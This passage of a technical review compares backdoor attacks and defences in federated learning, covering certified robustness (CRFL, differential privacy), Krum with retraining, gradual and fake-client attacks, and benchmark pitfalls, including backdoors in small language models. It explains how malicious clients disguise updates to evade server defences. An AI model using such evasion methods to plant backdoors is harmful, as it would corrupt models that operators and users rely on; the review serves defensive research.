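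Huang and Yang argue that closer imitation exposes an attacker in the frequencies of its gradients. They treat each gradient as a signal and split it into frequencies, as audio software does with sound. Attackers who aligned their gradients with honest ones concentrated their changes in a narrow band of middle frequencies, while an older attack spread them widely. Huang and Yang's defence, designed for swarms of drones without a central server, keeps only the frequencies most useful for the main task. Keeping 10% of them reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to about 15% and lowered accuracy by up to five points. They did not test DEFEAT or SPA. The result may also depend on the partly arbitrary order in which the software lists the weights.

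### Computation, access and secure aggregation

Inspecting models can be fairly quick. With 20 ResNet-18 models per round, MARS took 6.57 seconds, compared with 2.07 for plain averaging, 28.87 for Multi-Krum and 101.69 for DeepSight. It saves time partly by not scoring the fully connected layers, but this leaves them unchecked. When attackers poisoned only the final layer, this fast version accepted every attacker and rejected every honest client. The backdoor did not work, but the model learned nothing from honest clients in those rounds. Scoring every layer caught the attackers but led the server to reject a quarter of honest updates.

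Coward adds a short training run on about 1,000 images to each round, plus a test of each submitted model. It also needs two sets of running averages for the network's batch normalisation layers, which use them to rescale values inside the network. The server swaps between one set for the main task and another for the watermark. Without this swap, honest and malicious clients became hard to tell apart, so Coward may not suit networks that lack such layers. Another drawback is that the server plants a backdoor itself. Li, Gu and colleagues note that the watermark partly carries over to images from the main task, and count this as an advantage because honest training then erases it less. But it also means that someone who learned the server's trigger might be able to use it on the finished model, a risk the paper's tests do not measure.

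All three defences require the server to read each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents. MARS scores the neurons of every model, and the planted signals identify an attacker only if the server can test each client's model separately. An operator who uses these defences therefore has to give up the privacy that secure aggregation provides, which may be why hospitals or phone users agreed to take part.

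With secure aggregation, the server could still inspect the combined model. It might notice a weakened watermark and discard the round, but it would not know which client was responsible, so one attacker could repeatedly make the server discard honest work. The combined model is also harder to judge, because nine honest clients could keep the watermark strong enough to hide one malicious client's damage.

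Clients could help inspect the combined model, since they already receive it. According to Huang and Yang, *BaFFLe* (2020) uses feedback from clients and the model's performance on each class. Feedback about the combined model would not require the server to see individual updates. However, honest clients without triggered examples might not notice the backdoor, and malicious clients could report no problems.

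## Limiting the damage of updates that pass every test

A server might not need to tell malicious updates from honest ones if it could keep any single update from doing much harm. It would limit each client's influence on the model and rely on noise, honest training or a later repair to remove the small malicious changes that got through. An attacker could then imitate honest updates perfectly and still fail to plant a working backdoor.

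Suppose a backdoor works once the model has moved 3 units in a particular direction. The server caps every update at length 1 and averages ten per round, two of them malicious, so the attackers can add at most 0.2 units per round. If honest training removes 10% of the accumulated movement each round, the total levels off at 0.2/0.1, or 2, and the backdoor never works. If honest training removes only 5%, the total heads towards 4 and passes 3 in the 28th round. The server chooses the cap, but it cannot measure how fast honest training erases a backdoor it does not know about. That rate is probably low near convergence, when backdoors last longest.

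### What CRFL guarantees

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that clipping and noise can limit a backdoor's effect. Earlier defences clip the clients' updates, whereas CRFL clips the global model. After averaging the updates, the server scales down the model's weight vector if it is longer than $\rho_t$, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, and sends out the result. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and classifies each test input by a vote of their predictions.

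The vote produces a certificate for that input. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. If $p_A$ is larger, the server calculates a radius, and otherwise it abstains. When all $R$ attackers use the same settings, the radius is

$$\text{RAD} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,L\,R\,a}\,\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\big)}{\prod_{t}\big(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma)-1\big)}} .$$

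Here $L$ limits how strongly a change in a training example can change the gradient, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product in the formula runs over the rounds after the attack. The factor $a$ is the product of the attacker's weight in the average, the factor by which the attacker scales its update, its number of local training steps, its learning rate and the poisoned share of its data. If the trigger, measured as a vector added to the training input, is shorter than RAD, the poisoned model gives this test input the same label as a model trained without the attack.

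The guarantee covers any number of attackers, but the radius is inversely proportional to that number. The theorem assumes that all the attackers act together in one round and behave honestly in every other. It also assumes that they train in the ordinary way on poisoned data and then scale the result, so it does not cover an attacker who writes arbitrary numbers into the update. The loss must be convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks. Xie, Chen and colleagues tested only logistic regression and describe computing $L$ efficiently for general networks as an open question.

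In CRFL's default settings for MNIST, one of 20 clients attacks in round 10, poisons 5% of each batch and multiplies its update by 10. With $p_A = 0.7$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the formula gives a radius of about 1.29, which limits the length of trigger the certificate covers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white has length 1 and changing two has length 1.41, so the certificate covers only one such change. With four attackers the radius falls to 0.32. The trigger in the CRFL experiments had length 0.1, while the eight-by-eight white square that Li and colleagues used on MNIST in the RING study has length 8 on a black background.

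The product in the formula is meant to make the certified radius grow with honest training after the attack, since every factor below 1 enlarges the radius. In theory, endless honest training would make the model safe from a trigger of any size. In the MNIST test, however, the model's permitted length was at least 300 times the noise level, which makes each factor almost exactly 1. Xie, Chen and colleagues found that more rounds did not raise the largest certified radius and attributed this to numerical precision, but exact arithmetic would hardly help. Lowering a factor to 0.95 would require noise on each weight about half as large as the permitted length of the whole model. The researchers did observe that the distance between a poisoned model and a clean one shrank during later honest training, so honest clients were repairing the model faster than can be certified with this proof.

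More noise during training allows the model to be certified against larger triggers but makes it less accurate. *CRFL* reports this trade-off on all three of its datasets. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against F3BA, an attack that tunes its trigger. Noise strong enough to stop the attack in most rounds reduced the model's main-task accuracy by nearly half compared with plain averaging.

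### Why CerP's success does not contradict the theorem

Lyu and colleagues tested 13 defences, including CRFL. CerP's attack success rate under CRFL was 93.66% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on LOAN. The experiment violated almost all of the theorem's conditions, so these results do not refute it.

| | CRFL's certificate | CerP's test on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an attack | One | Repeated, from round 10 onwards |
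| Malicious clients | Any number, but the radius shrinks as it grows | Up to four of the 20 in a round |
| Model | Convex loss | ResNet-18, which is not convex |
| Malicious training | Ordinary training, then scaling | Extra penalties in the loss |
| Trigger | Shorter than the certified radius | Tuned during the attack, with no certified radius |

Xie, Chen and colleagues suggest extending the proof to attacks that recur at fixed intervals by applying it to each interval in turn, but they do not work out a radius for this case.

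In Lyu and colleagues' test, CRFL may also have used too little noise to have much effect. The undisguised Sybil attack succeeded 71.88% of the time, and main-task accuracy was about 71%, close to the results under defences that barely interfered with training. CerP's high success rate is therefore evidence against relying on CRFL at those settings, but not against using heavier noise, which would have reduced accuracy.

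Even a valid certificate would not fully protect against tuned triggers. It guarantees that the poisoned model will classify an input as the clean model would. If a tuned trigger already causes the clean model to misclassify inputs, as DPOT's did about half the time on CIFAR-10, the poisoned model can make the same errors without violating the guarantee.

Newer work on centralised training closes this gap by treating changes to the test input as part of the attack. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on the number of corrupted training examples, the changes to their features and labels, and the change to the test input. The method can combine many kinds of noise and data sampling, but its guarantee holds only within the chosen limits. It also assumes an attacker who corrupts data, whereas a malicious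 client can submit any weights.

### Guarantees against any attack by a few clients

Differential privacy can limit the damage from arbitrary updates. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a server that clips every update and adds noise to the sum, which limits how much any one client can change the finished model. The limit holds throughout training and for any attack strategy, provided the number of malicious clients is bounded. RING's cancelling noise does not get around this guarantee, because the server adds its own noise, which the colluders cannot predict.

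The definition of differential privacy shows how the guarantee weakens as attackers join. Leaving aside a small allowance for failure, one client can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, and $k$ clients by at most $e^{k\epsilon}$. In the worst case, the attackers lower the winning label's probability by that factor and raise the runner-up's by the same factor. The prediction is therefore safe if

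$$\frac{P_A}{P_B} > e^{2k\epsilon},$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the two labels' probabilities, averaged over the randomness in training. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the prediction withstands two attackers. Halving $\epsilon$ would raise this to five if the probabilities stayed the same. But a smaller $\epsilon$ requires more noise, and if that noise brought the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3, the prediction would withstand only one.

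In experiments, Xie, Li and colleagues likewise found that moderate privacy increased the number of attackers that predictions could withstand, while very strong privacy reduced it, probably because the model had become less accurate. More uneven client data also reduced it. The guarantee suits a system whose operator can keep the number of malicious clients very small, which is difficult if an attacker can enrol many fake clients.

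Another approach, Ensemble FL, limits each client's influence without adding noise. According to Xie, Li and colleagues, it trains perhaps 500 global models on different subsets of clients and takes a majority vote. A malicious client can corrupt only the models trained on subsets that include it, but the operator has to train hundreds of models.

### Two defences for two sizes of update (Hammer and Anvil)

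Fenaux and colleagues try to limit the damage without a formal certificate, by applying an aggregation rule such as Krum and then retraining the model on clean data. The two steps have opposite weaknesses, since the aggregation rule should work better as the distance $\delta$ between the average malicious update and the average honest one grows, and retraining should work better as $\delta$ shrinks.

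Fenaux and colleagues infer that there is some distance $\delta_1$ above which the first step always works, and some distance $\delta_2$ below which retraining always works. To evade both, an attacker has to stay between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. For example, if Krum stopped everything above 5 and retraining removed everything below 3, an attacker could still succeed with a distance of 4. The combination is secure only if the two ranges meet or overlap. Fenaux and colleagues' argument does not prove that they do, so the researchers test this by experiment.

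#### The attacker

Because their attacker sees the honest updates, it can compute their mean, $\Delta_b$. Against Krum, it combines this with a backdoored update $\Delta_m$ and submits the mixture:

$$\Delta = \alpha\,\Delta_m + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_b .$$

The attacker submits a mixture of its backdoored update and the average of the honest updates. It makes the backdoored update's weight, $\alpha$, as large as it can while still getting the lowest Krum score. With one malicious client among 20, Krum selected the attacker's update in every round, and $\alpha$ stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The global model therefore received about half of the backdoored update each round, compared with a twentieth under plain averaging. Main-task accuracy rose because the mixture included the average of the honest updates, whereas Krum normally uses only a single client's update.

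Norm clipping is easier to evade, since the attacker only has to scale its update to the permitted length. The median of means, which averages clients' updates in random groups and takes the median of the group averages, withstood one attacker but not two.

#### The repair

Fenaux and colleagues retrained the model by adapting super-fine-tuning, a method from centralised training that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate to remove a backdoor. On federated models, super-fine-tuning ruined accuracy and left the backdoor in place until they also clipped the gradients. The server runs the adapted method once, after federated training has finished, and needs clean data amounting to 1% to 4% of the training set.

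The original version of the paper, from September 2025, tested the combinations on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, IID data and every client taking part in every round. The table gives attack success rates for a small fixed trigger after retraining on 2,000 clean images, and the range of main-task accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Server's rule during training | 1 malicious | 2 malicious | 4 malicious | 8 malicious | Accuracy |
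|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.47 | 93.68 | 91.51 | 98.70 | 79.0–82.2 |
| Norm clipping | 17.33 | 40.33 | 67.86 | 83.99 | 83.5–84.2 |
| Median of means | 4.83 | 84.73 | 96.69 | 90.83 | 78.7–81.8 |
| Krum | 11.74 | 10.91 | 19.11 | 36.28 | 74.9–76.2 |

Before retraining, the attack on Krum had succeeded at least 96.94% of the time in all four cases. Only the combination with Krum, called Krum⁺, always kept the success rate below 50%, the level at which Fenaux and colleagues count an attack as successful. That threshold is generous to the defence, since with eight malicious clients more than a third of triggered images still received the attacker's label. The model that clients use during training also contains the full backdoor until it is repaired at the end.

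Fenaux and colleagues report that retraining lowered accuracy by at most about four percentage points compared with Krum alone. But Krum⁺ was about eight points less accurate than norm clipping followed by the same retraining, and its accuracy fell to between 57% and 64% with only 500 clean images. On MNIST, retraining lowered accuracy by at most 0.59 points, but the server could have reached 94.67% by training on its own clean images, not far below the lowest Krum⁺ result of 97.39%.

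Another of their experiments suggests that how firmly a backdoor is planted depends on more than the size of the updates that planted it. Model replacement produces very large updates, yet it reached a success rate of 100% under Krum, which should have rejected them. On a model trained with plain averaging, retraining alone reduced the rate from 99.84% to 6.29%, though updates that large should have made the backdoor hard to remove.

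They tested Forget-Me-Not, an attack designed to survive super-fine-tuning, and retraining alone cut its success rate from 95.5% to 35.70%. But they did not build an attack that both passes Krum and trains the backdoor to survive the repair. Their attacker makes its update as large as it can be while still passing Krum, which would be the best strategy only if the update's size determined how durable the backdoor is. Both triggers in their main tests were fixed patterns, so the results do not show how retraining affects a tuned trigger that already works on a clean model.

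### Attacks that add a little in each round

The distance $\delta$ describes a single round, but retraining has to undo the changes accumulated over all rounds. An attacker can therefore keep every update small and still leave a large change behind. Fenaux and colleagues tested norm clipping with eight malicious clients out of 20, and the attack eventually succeeded under every cap they tried. Tighter caps only delayed the attack, and they lowered accuracy by up to 20%. Retraining could not undo the result either, as the table shows.

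Krum⁺ did better against an attacker that contributed throughout training, so a final repair can sometimes work despite accumulated damage. That evidence covers a fixed training period, and the argument does not bound how much damage may build up over a longer one.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that accumulation is a general problem for rules that judge each round separately, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. Attacks such as LIE hide in the random variation of honest gradients. This variation averages out over time, but a constant malicious push does not, so however long training lasts, the model keeps an error proportional to the share of malicious clients and to the variance of honest gradients. Their proof concerns attacks on main-task accuracy, and they treat backdoors as a separate open problem, but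 a backdoor can build up in the same way.

One remedy is momentum, in which every client sends a running average of its gradients. Suppose honest gradients vary with a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker adds a push of 0.3. The push can't be detected in one round. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 but leaves the push at 0.3, which is now three standard deviations from the honest mean.

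Later papers found ways around momentum. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) attacks centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues had paired with momentum. This rule limits how far each update may lie from a reference update. The attackers add perturbations at right angles to the reference, and momentum helps them keep pushing in the same direction from round to round because it makes the reference change slowly. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulates three workers who take turns being malicious, and finds that training with momentum can drift to a poor solution. Karimireddy and colleagues had already noted that no method can converge if the malicious clients may change every round, and they suggested registering participants in advance. Like FLDetector and FedMAST, momentum works only if the same clients keep returning under fixed identities.

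### What a tight limit does to unusual honest clients

Averaging over time also assumes that honest clients differ only by chance. If their data are non-IID, a client with unusual data pushes the model in its own direction in every round, and momentum makes that push stand out just as it does an attacker's.

Limits on influence have the same difficulty. In the example at the start of this section, the two clients could be honest hospitals that treat a rare disease, and the 3 units could be the change the model needs to recognise it. If training on the other hospitals' data erases 10% of their contribution each round, the cap that stops the backdoor also stops the model from learning the disease, while a looser cap would let both through.

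Karimireddy and colleagues observed such a loss without any attacker. They trained on a version of MNIST in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Models trained with Krum, the median or the geometric median learned only the two most common digits, because gradients from the rarer digits lay too far from the centre.

Krum⁺ inherits this problem from Krum, and its repair can restore rare classes only if the server's clean data include them. Fenaux and colleagues tested Krum⁺ on moderately uneven data. It kept the attack success rate below 50% for every number of attackers they tested, and accuracy after retraining was between 72.55% and 74.28%. But the clean images came from the same pool as the clients' data, so they represented all the clients together. An operator who cannot see the clients' data would find it hard to collect such a representative set.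 The paper also reports only overall accuracy, which could stay almost unchanged even if the model performed badly for the few clients with the most unusual data.

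## How far the experiments can be trusted

In a simulation, the researchers choose how many clients are malicious, and that choice can determine whether an attack succeeds. In the DarkFed paper, Li and colleagues tested 3DFed, the attack that adjusts its disguise after each round, against a server that only clipped the norm of each update. 3DFed succeeded 98.71% of the time when 20% of clients were malicious, but only 0.52% of the time when 1% were.

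Li and colleagues blame dilution by honest updates, but the attackers also take part less often. If the test used the paper's usual 100 clients, with 20 selected per round, then 1% is a single client that takes part in one round in five. It would need about twenty times as many rounds as 20 malicious clients to send the same number of malicious updates.

### How many clients an attacker could control

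Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, consider compromising even 1% of clients unrealistic for a large service. From surveys and discussions with specialists, they put the practical limit at about 0.1% for an attacker who can only change the data on a device, and at about 0.01% for one who breaks into the device and rewrites its updates. CerP, 3DFed and DarkFed all need control over training or the update, so the lower limit applies to them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 0.01% of its clients is about 100,000 phones and 20% is about 200 million.

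The estimate is based largely on what an attack would cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, pay for access to a network of hijacked devices, or build such a network by exploiting a security hole in a popular app. The attacker would also have to avoid Android's anti-abuse checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the target app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with these resources could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control at least 10% of the devices, but would probably control the server too and so have no need to disguise an update.

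Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested untargeted poisoning with realistic shares of malicious clients. On FEMNIST with plain averaging, main-task accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% rewrote their updates. With simple defences such as norm clipping, even 1% of malicious clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They conclude that such defences are enough for production systems.

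That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to backdoors. An untargeted attacker has to outweigh honest training on ordinary inputs, whereas few honest clients have data that contradict a backdoor. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, eight attackers among 80,000 clients (0.01%) achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. In *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, Neves (2025) had one of 1,000 clients attack over 1,000 rounds. The server selected it only about 15 times, yet three backdoors ended with success rates between 79% and 97%.

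Neither of those servers had a defence. A3FL succeeded under norm clipping with one compromised client in 100, the share at which 3DFed failed, so 1% is not a general threshold. But a tuned trigger like A3FL's can partly work even on a clean model. None of these tests combines a share as small as 0.01% with a defence.

### Whether fake clients restore the share

The DarkFed paper makes up for the shortage of attackers by adding fake clients, which Cao and Gong had argued take few resources to emulate. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) applies this argument to Google's next-word prediction, and proposes that an attacker could simulate the participating phones on a laptop.

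Google's own description of its system makes this look harder. In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) explain that the server uses Android's remote attestation, which helps to ensure that only genuine devices and applications take part. An emulator would have to pass this check. Bonawitz and colleagues claim only "some protection" against poisoning from compromised devices, and they leave aside people who use many unmodified phones to steer a model. The system may have changed since 2019.

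With a check of this kind, each fake client would need a real phone, so the attacker would have to pay the $25 that an emulator saves. If the application on the phone also had to be genuine, DarkFed could not add its penalties to the training loss, but DPOT would still be possible because it changes only the data.

Even where nobody checks devices, the number of fake clients an attacker needs grows with the size of the service. To make up 20% of all clients, the attacker has to add one fake client for every four genuine ones, which is 250 emulated phones for an app with 1,000 users and 250 million for one with a billion.

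Mozaffari and colleagues estimate what the smaller attack would cost. They assume that an attacker pays $1 for each hijacked device and that one device in 100 runs the target application. To get 100 compromised clients with real data, the attacker would have to hijack 10,000 devices for $10,000, while 100 fake clients would cost $100. These figures rest on assumptions, but fake clients would still be cheaper even if the assumptions were far off.

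Mozaffari and colleagues also found that a small amount of real data makes fake clients much more effective. They ran untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 against a server that takes the median of each weight, with 20% of clients malicious. Fake clients without data reduced accuracy to 32.78%. Their mixed attack, which generated images for the fake clients from one real client's data, reduced it to 13.29%. Fully compromised clients reduced it to 10.61%, but at eighty times the cost.

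In a group of hospitals or banks, contracts bind the members and each one is known by name, so an attacker cannot register more of them. But in a group of ten, taking over one member gives the attacker 10% of the clients. Neves tested a group of 20 institutions, four of them malicious, and two of the backdoors exceeded a 90% success rate on a server without a defence. The shares of malicious clients that researchers commonly assume are therefore numerically plausible for small groups of institutions and for open services with weak registration, but implausible for a phone keyboard.

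### A common benchmark reorders the defences

Dao and colleagues built BackFed because researchers had been testing attacks and defences under conditions too different for their results to be compared. In its main CIFAR-10 tests, ten of the 100 clients are malicious, and the server selects ten clients per round. A Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 controls how unevenly the data is divided among the clients. Training starts from a model that honest clients have trained for 2,000 rounds. Each defence then runs for 300 rounds without an attack so that training can adjust to it, followed by 300 rounds with the attack.

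The attack's schedule mattered as much as the defence did. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for the same fixed trigger. In the first column, the attackers send unscaled updates whenever the server selects them. In the second, they take part in only one round and scale up their updates.

| Server's rule | Repeated, unscaled | One round, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 99.4 |
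| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 23.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 100.0 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 |

Norm clipping and the trimmed mean stopped the large updates but did little against a stream of small ones. Krum stopped the small updates but did little against the large ones, because the scaled malicious updates lay close to each other. A paper that tested only one of these two attack schedules could have ranked Krum first or nearly last. RFA, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold also made the attack with repeated small updates clearly more successful than it was with no defence.

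Defences that try to identify attackers ranked differently on different datasets, as measured by the percentage of malicious updates each one caught when the attackers used the fixed trigger.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5 | 69.4 |
| DeepSight | 10.4 | 93.7 |
| RFLBAT | 36.2 | 23.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 26.3 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6 | 42.7 |

Dao and colleagues call Multi-Krum the best detector, which reverses the ranking in the papers that introduced FLAME and RFLBAT. However, they gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. Even so, it missed about three-quarters of them on FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious. With so many honest updates gone, the backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging. BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.1%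 of honest updates in rounds without an attacker, far more than the 31% in the Coward paper's test on strongly uneven CIFAR-10 data.

BackFed also reports errors in other researchers' code that affect published results. The official A3FL code lets triggered images take values between −2 and 2, although according to the paper valid values lie between 0 and 1. Correcting this weakened the attack significantly. BackFed's own version of A3FL still reached a 90.0% success rate under norm clipping, but with 10% of clients malicious. The 3DFed code implements DeepSight incorrectly, which makes DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates, so any result for 3DFed against DeepSight that relies on this code is doubtful.

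BackFed shows how easily a ranking of attacks can change, but it reports no results for CerP, 3DFed or DarkFed, so it can't be used to rank those three.

### A gradual attack and two newer defences

Neves compared 3DFed with his own attack, MIGO, which adds a backdoor over hundreds of rounds. After each batch, the malicious client pulls its model back if it is more than a set distance from the global model. Before submitting, it pulls the model into a second, usually smaller region. The attacker sets that region's size from the last few changes in the global model, which shrink as honest clients converge. If the server concentrates on one layer, the client can copy that layer from a model it has trained honestly and keep the backdoor in the others.

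Neves used backdoors that work on unaltered inputs. One made the model classify dogs as trucks, and another did the same with Southwest Airlines planes. For 300 rounds, three of the ten clients in each round were malicious. The table gives the highest backdoor accuracy reached at any point on CIFAR-10, in per cent. FreqFed is the defence that analyses frequencies, and FLShield is the one that has clients assess each other's models.

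| Server's rule | 3DFed, dogs | 3DFed, planes | MIGO, dogs | MIGO, planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 55.6 | 89.3 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| FreqFed | 0.2 | 4.1 | 90.4 | 99.5 |
| FLShield | 80.2 | 98.5 | 81.8 | 98.5 |

3DFed partly evaded FLShield. FLShield groups models by the angles between them, and 3DFed's noise scattered the colluders across several groups, so the server usually removed only some of them. The dog backdoor's success rate fell from 80.2% to 37.7% a hundred rounds after the attack and to 2.3% after six hundred, while the plane backdoor still worked 64.1% of the time. Against FreqFed, 3DFed's feedback showed that the server was rejecting its updates, and the attack tried other settings before it stopped adapting. The feedback didn't help, and the attack kept failing, because none of 3DFed's disguises changes the frequencies that FreqFed examines.

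MIGO's lead over 3DFed is less certain than the table suggests. Neves searched for good settings for every attack, but MIGO's attacker may know which defence the server runs, and Neves chose the size of MIGO's region to suit each defence. Using the highest value from any round also makes every attack look stronger.

A third backdoor shows why these tests need a baseline. Neves removed all dogs from the honest clients' data and had the attacker label dogs as cats. Model replacement reached 87.1% on this task under FLShield even though its updates failed to plant a backdoor, because a model trained without dogs often classifies them as cats.

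FreqFed's results against model replacement show that a high average detection rate does not make a defence safe. FreqFed removed every malicious update in 299 of the 300 rounds, but in the other round it accepted all three malicious updates and rejected all the honest ones. The attackers had tripled the size of their updates, so accepting them once nearly replaced the global model, and the dog backdoor's success rate reached 89.4%.

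Results for 3DFed under norm clipping vary widely: 98.71% with a fifth of clients malicious, 0.52% with 1%, and between 55.6% and 89.3% for two of Neves's backdoors with three attackers in every round. The tests also used different triggers and clipping bounds, so the share of malicious clients does not explain all of the variation, and each figure applies only to the conditions of its test.

### Splitting a trigger or adding attackers

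*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, November 2026) found that most of an effect credited to DBA, an attack that splits a trigger among malicious clients, had another cause. DBA's designers reported that four such clients beat a single attacker with the whole trigger. That comparison both splits the trigger and raises the number of attackers from one to four.

Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed or coordinated backdoors, and none compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same attackers. They made that comparison in 875 paired training runs, in which either one or four attackers used the whole trigger, or four attackers used one piece each. Adding attackers raised the average success rate by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points. When both versions had an equal chance to be tuned, the effect of splitting the trigger among the same attackers ranged from a fall of 16.5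 points to a rise of 18.5.

They also reproduced DBA's original setting, in which attackers send enlarged updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, attackers with the split trigger kept 8.5 points more success than a single attacker who sent one update, similar to what DBA's designers had found. But four attackers with the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more, and a single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of them. BackFed had also found the whole fixed trigger more successful than DBA, by 58.2% to 37.8%, with equal numbers of attackers on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging.

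Splitting the trigger helped when its pieces were far apart. On CIFAR-10, after 100 honest rounds, the split trigger was 9.6 points behind the whole trigger with DBA's compact layout, but 16.6 points ahead with the same pieces in the four corners of the image.

A model trained on pieces of the trigger also responds to a single piece, at a median of 86% of its success rate for the full trigger, compared with 19% for a model trained on the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that use DBA as a test and found that none checked whether individual pieces still worked after the defence. In their own tests, a repair that removed the full trigger also suppressed the pieces, but another defence could remove the full trigger and leave the pieces working.

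The experiments cover image patches and, in most runs, plain, unscaled training. They do not test updates that imitate honest ones. CerP's main comparison avoids DBA's flaw because its undisguised Sybil baseline used the same malicious clients. DarkFed openly argues for adding attackers in the form of fake clients, and these results support its premise that the number of attackers matters a great deal.

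### Choices that move the results

Starting from a trained model favours the attacker. The tests of DarkFed and MIGO, BackFed's main tests and those by Lian and colleagues all began with models that had already learned the main task, so their agreement is not evidence about the early rounds. A3FL may have done poorly in Zhang, Gong and Reiter's tests because the attack began early in training.

Papers also differ in how unevenly they divide data among clients. Dao and colleagues found Dirichlet parameters of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in common use. The choice affects how well defences work, and FoolsGold, for example, had weaker results on uneven MNIST data. Results also depend on whether the attackers share the same data. Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to leave lasting backdoors, worked less well in BackFed when each malicious client had its own dataset, because the clients' malicious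 updates then pointed in different directions.

A longer attack gives a small group of attackers more chances, as Neves's experiment with a single attacker among 1,000 clients shows. Which rounds researchers report can matter just as much. Under RLR, the rule that reverses the server's step where clients disagree, BackFed's fixed trigger reached a 100% success rate in at least one round on CIFAR-10 but averaged only 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Researchers could call the defence a failure or a success on the basis of the same run, depending on which figure they used. Of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 did not report what happened after the attackers stopped.

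Tuning only one of two methods can make it look better than the other when it isn't. Lian and colleagues first chose the attackers' number of training passes to suit the whole trigger, and the split trigger trailed it by up to 56.1 points on small image networks. When they picked the best number of passes for each version, the split trigger did as well or slightly better. Comparisons of defences have the same problem, because designers usually tune their own defence and run rival ones at default settings or settings from older papers.

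Finally, researchers count success in two ways. Some include triggered images that already belong to the target class, and others leave them out. If a share $q$ of the test images belongs to the target class and the model gives the target label to a share $a$ of those, the two rates are related by

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = q\,a + (1-q)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{others}} .$$

The DarkFed paper seems to measure attack success both with and without images of the target class. It says that its success rates include these images, which is why its clean CIFAR-10 model scores 8.77% and failed attacks in its main comparison score about 9%. Yet with 1% of clients malicious, model replacement and 3DFed score about 0.5%. These figures are probably from CIFAR-10 too, because the accuracies beside them are about 90% and the results for 20% malicious clients exactly match the CIFAR-10 figures for norm clipping.

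The likely explanation is that the 1% results leave out the target class. On CIFAR-10, $q$ is 0.1. If the model recognises 90% of the target class, a rate of 0.52% on the other images becomes 9.5% on all images, in line with the paper's other failed attacks. Leaving out the target class hardly changes the rate for successful attacks, since 98.71% on all images corresponds to about 98.6% on the others. The contrast between 20% and 1% therefore stands, but a reader who compared 0.5% with 9% would see a difference between two attacks that had both failed.

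### Language models and deployed systems

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. The CerP experiments used images and loan records, and the DarkFed experiments used only images. BackFed includes two language tasks, predicting the next word in Reddit comments (83,293 clients) and classifying tweets as positive or negative (660,120 clients). Model replacement by 10% of clients succeeded more than 95% of the time on both tasks, and the backdoors were still in place 200 rounds after the attack ended.

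These results provide little evidence about attacks that imitate honest updates. Dao and colleagues report them with no defence in place, and they come from model replacement, the attack that norm clipping stops most easily. The models were also weak. The Reddit model had a perplexity of about 198, equivalent to choosing each word from 198 equally likely ones, and the tweet classifier was 72.69% accurate on a task with two possible answers.

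Neves, however, found that a backdoor in a similar Reddit model did not last. MIGO reached a 100% success rate, but even with an attacker in every round of the attack, the rate fell to 39.3% a hundred rounds after the attack stopped and to zero within three hundred. BackFed used more attackers, scaled their updates and poisoned all their examples. Any of these differences could explain why its backdoor lasted.

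Both Reddit models are LSTMs, which are older and much smaller than current language models. Lian and colleagues say it is an open problem whether attackers could split a text trigger among clients who jointly train a language model to follow instructions. It is also unknown whether random text would work as well for a fake client as random images did in DarkFed.

Deployed systems also give attackers and defenders less information than the simulations do. In the system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the server selects a few hundred phones per round from perhaps tens of thousands available. If 0.01% of clients were malicious and a round had 300 participants, the attacker would see the global model in about 3% of rounds. DarkFed's forecast, LGA's layer lengths and 3DFed's feedback all rely on global models from consecutive rounds, which the attacker would rarely have.

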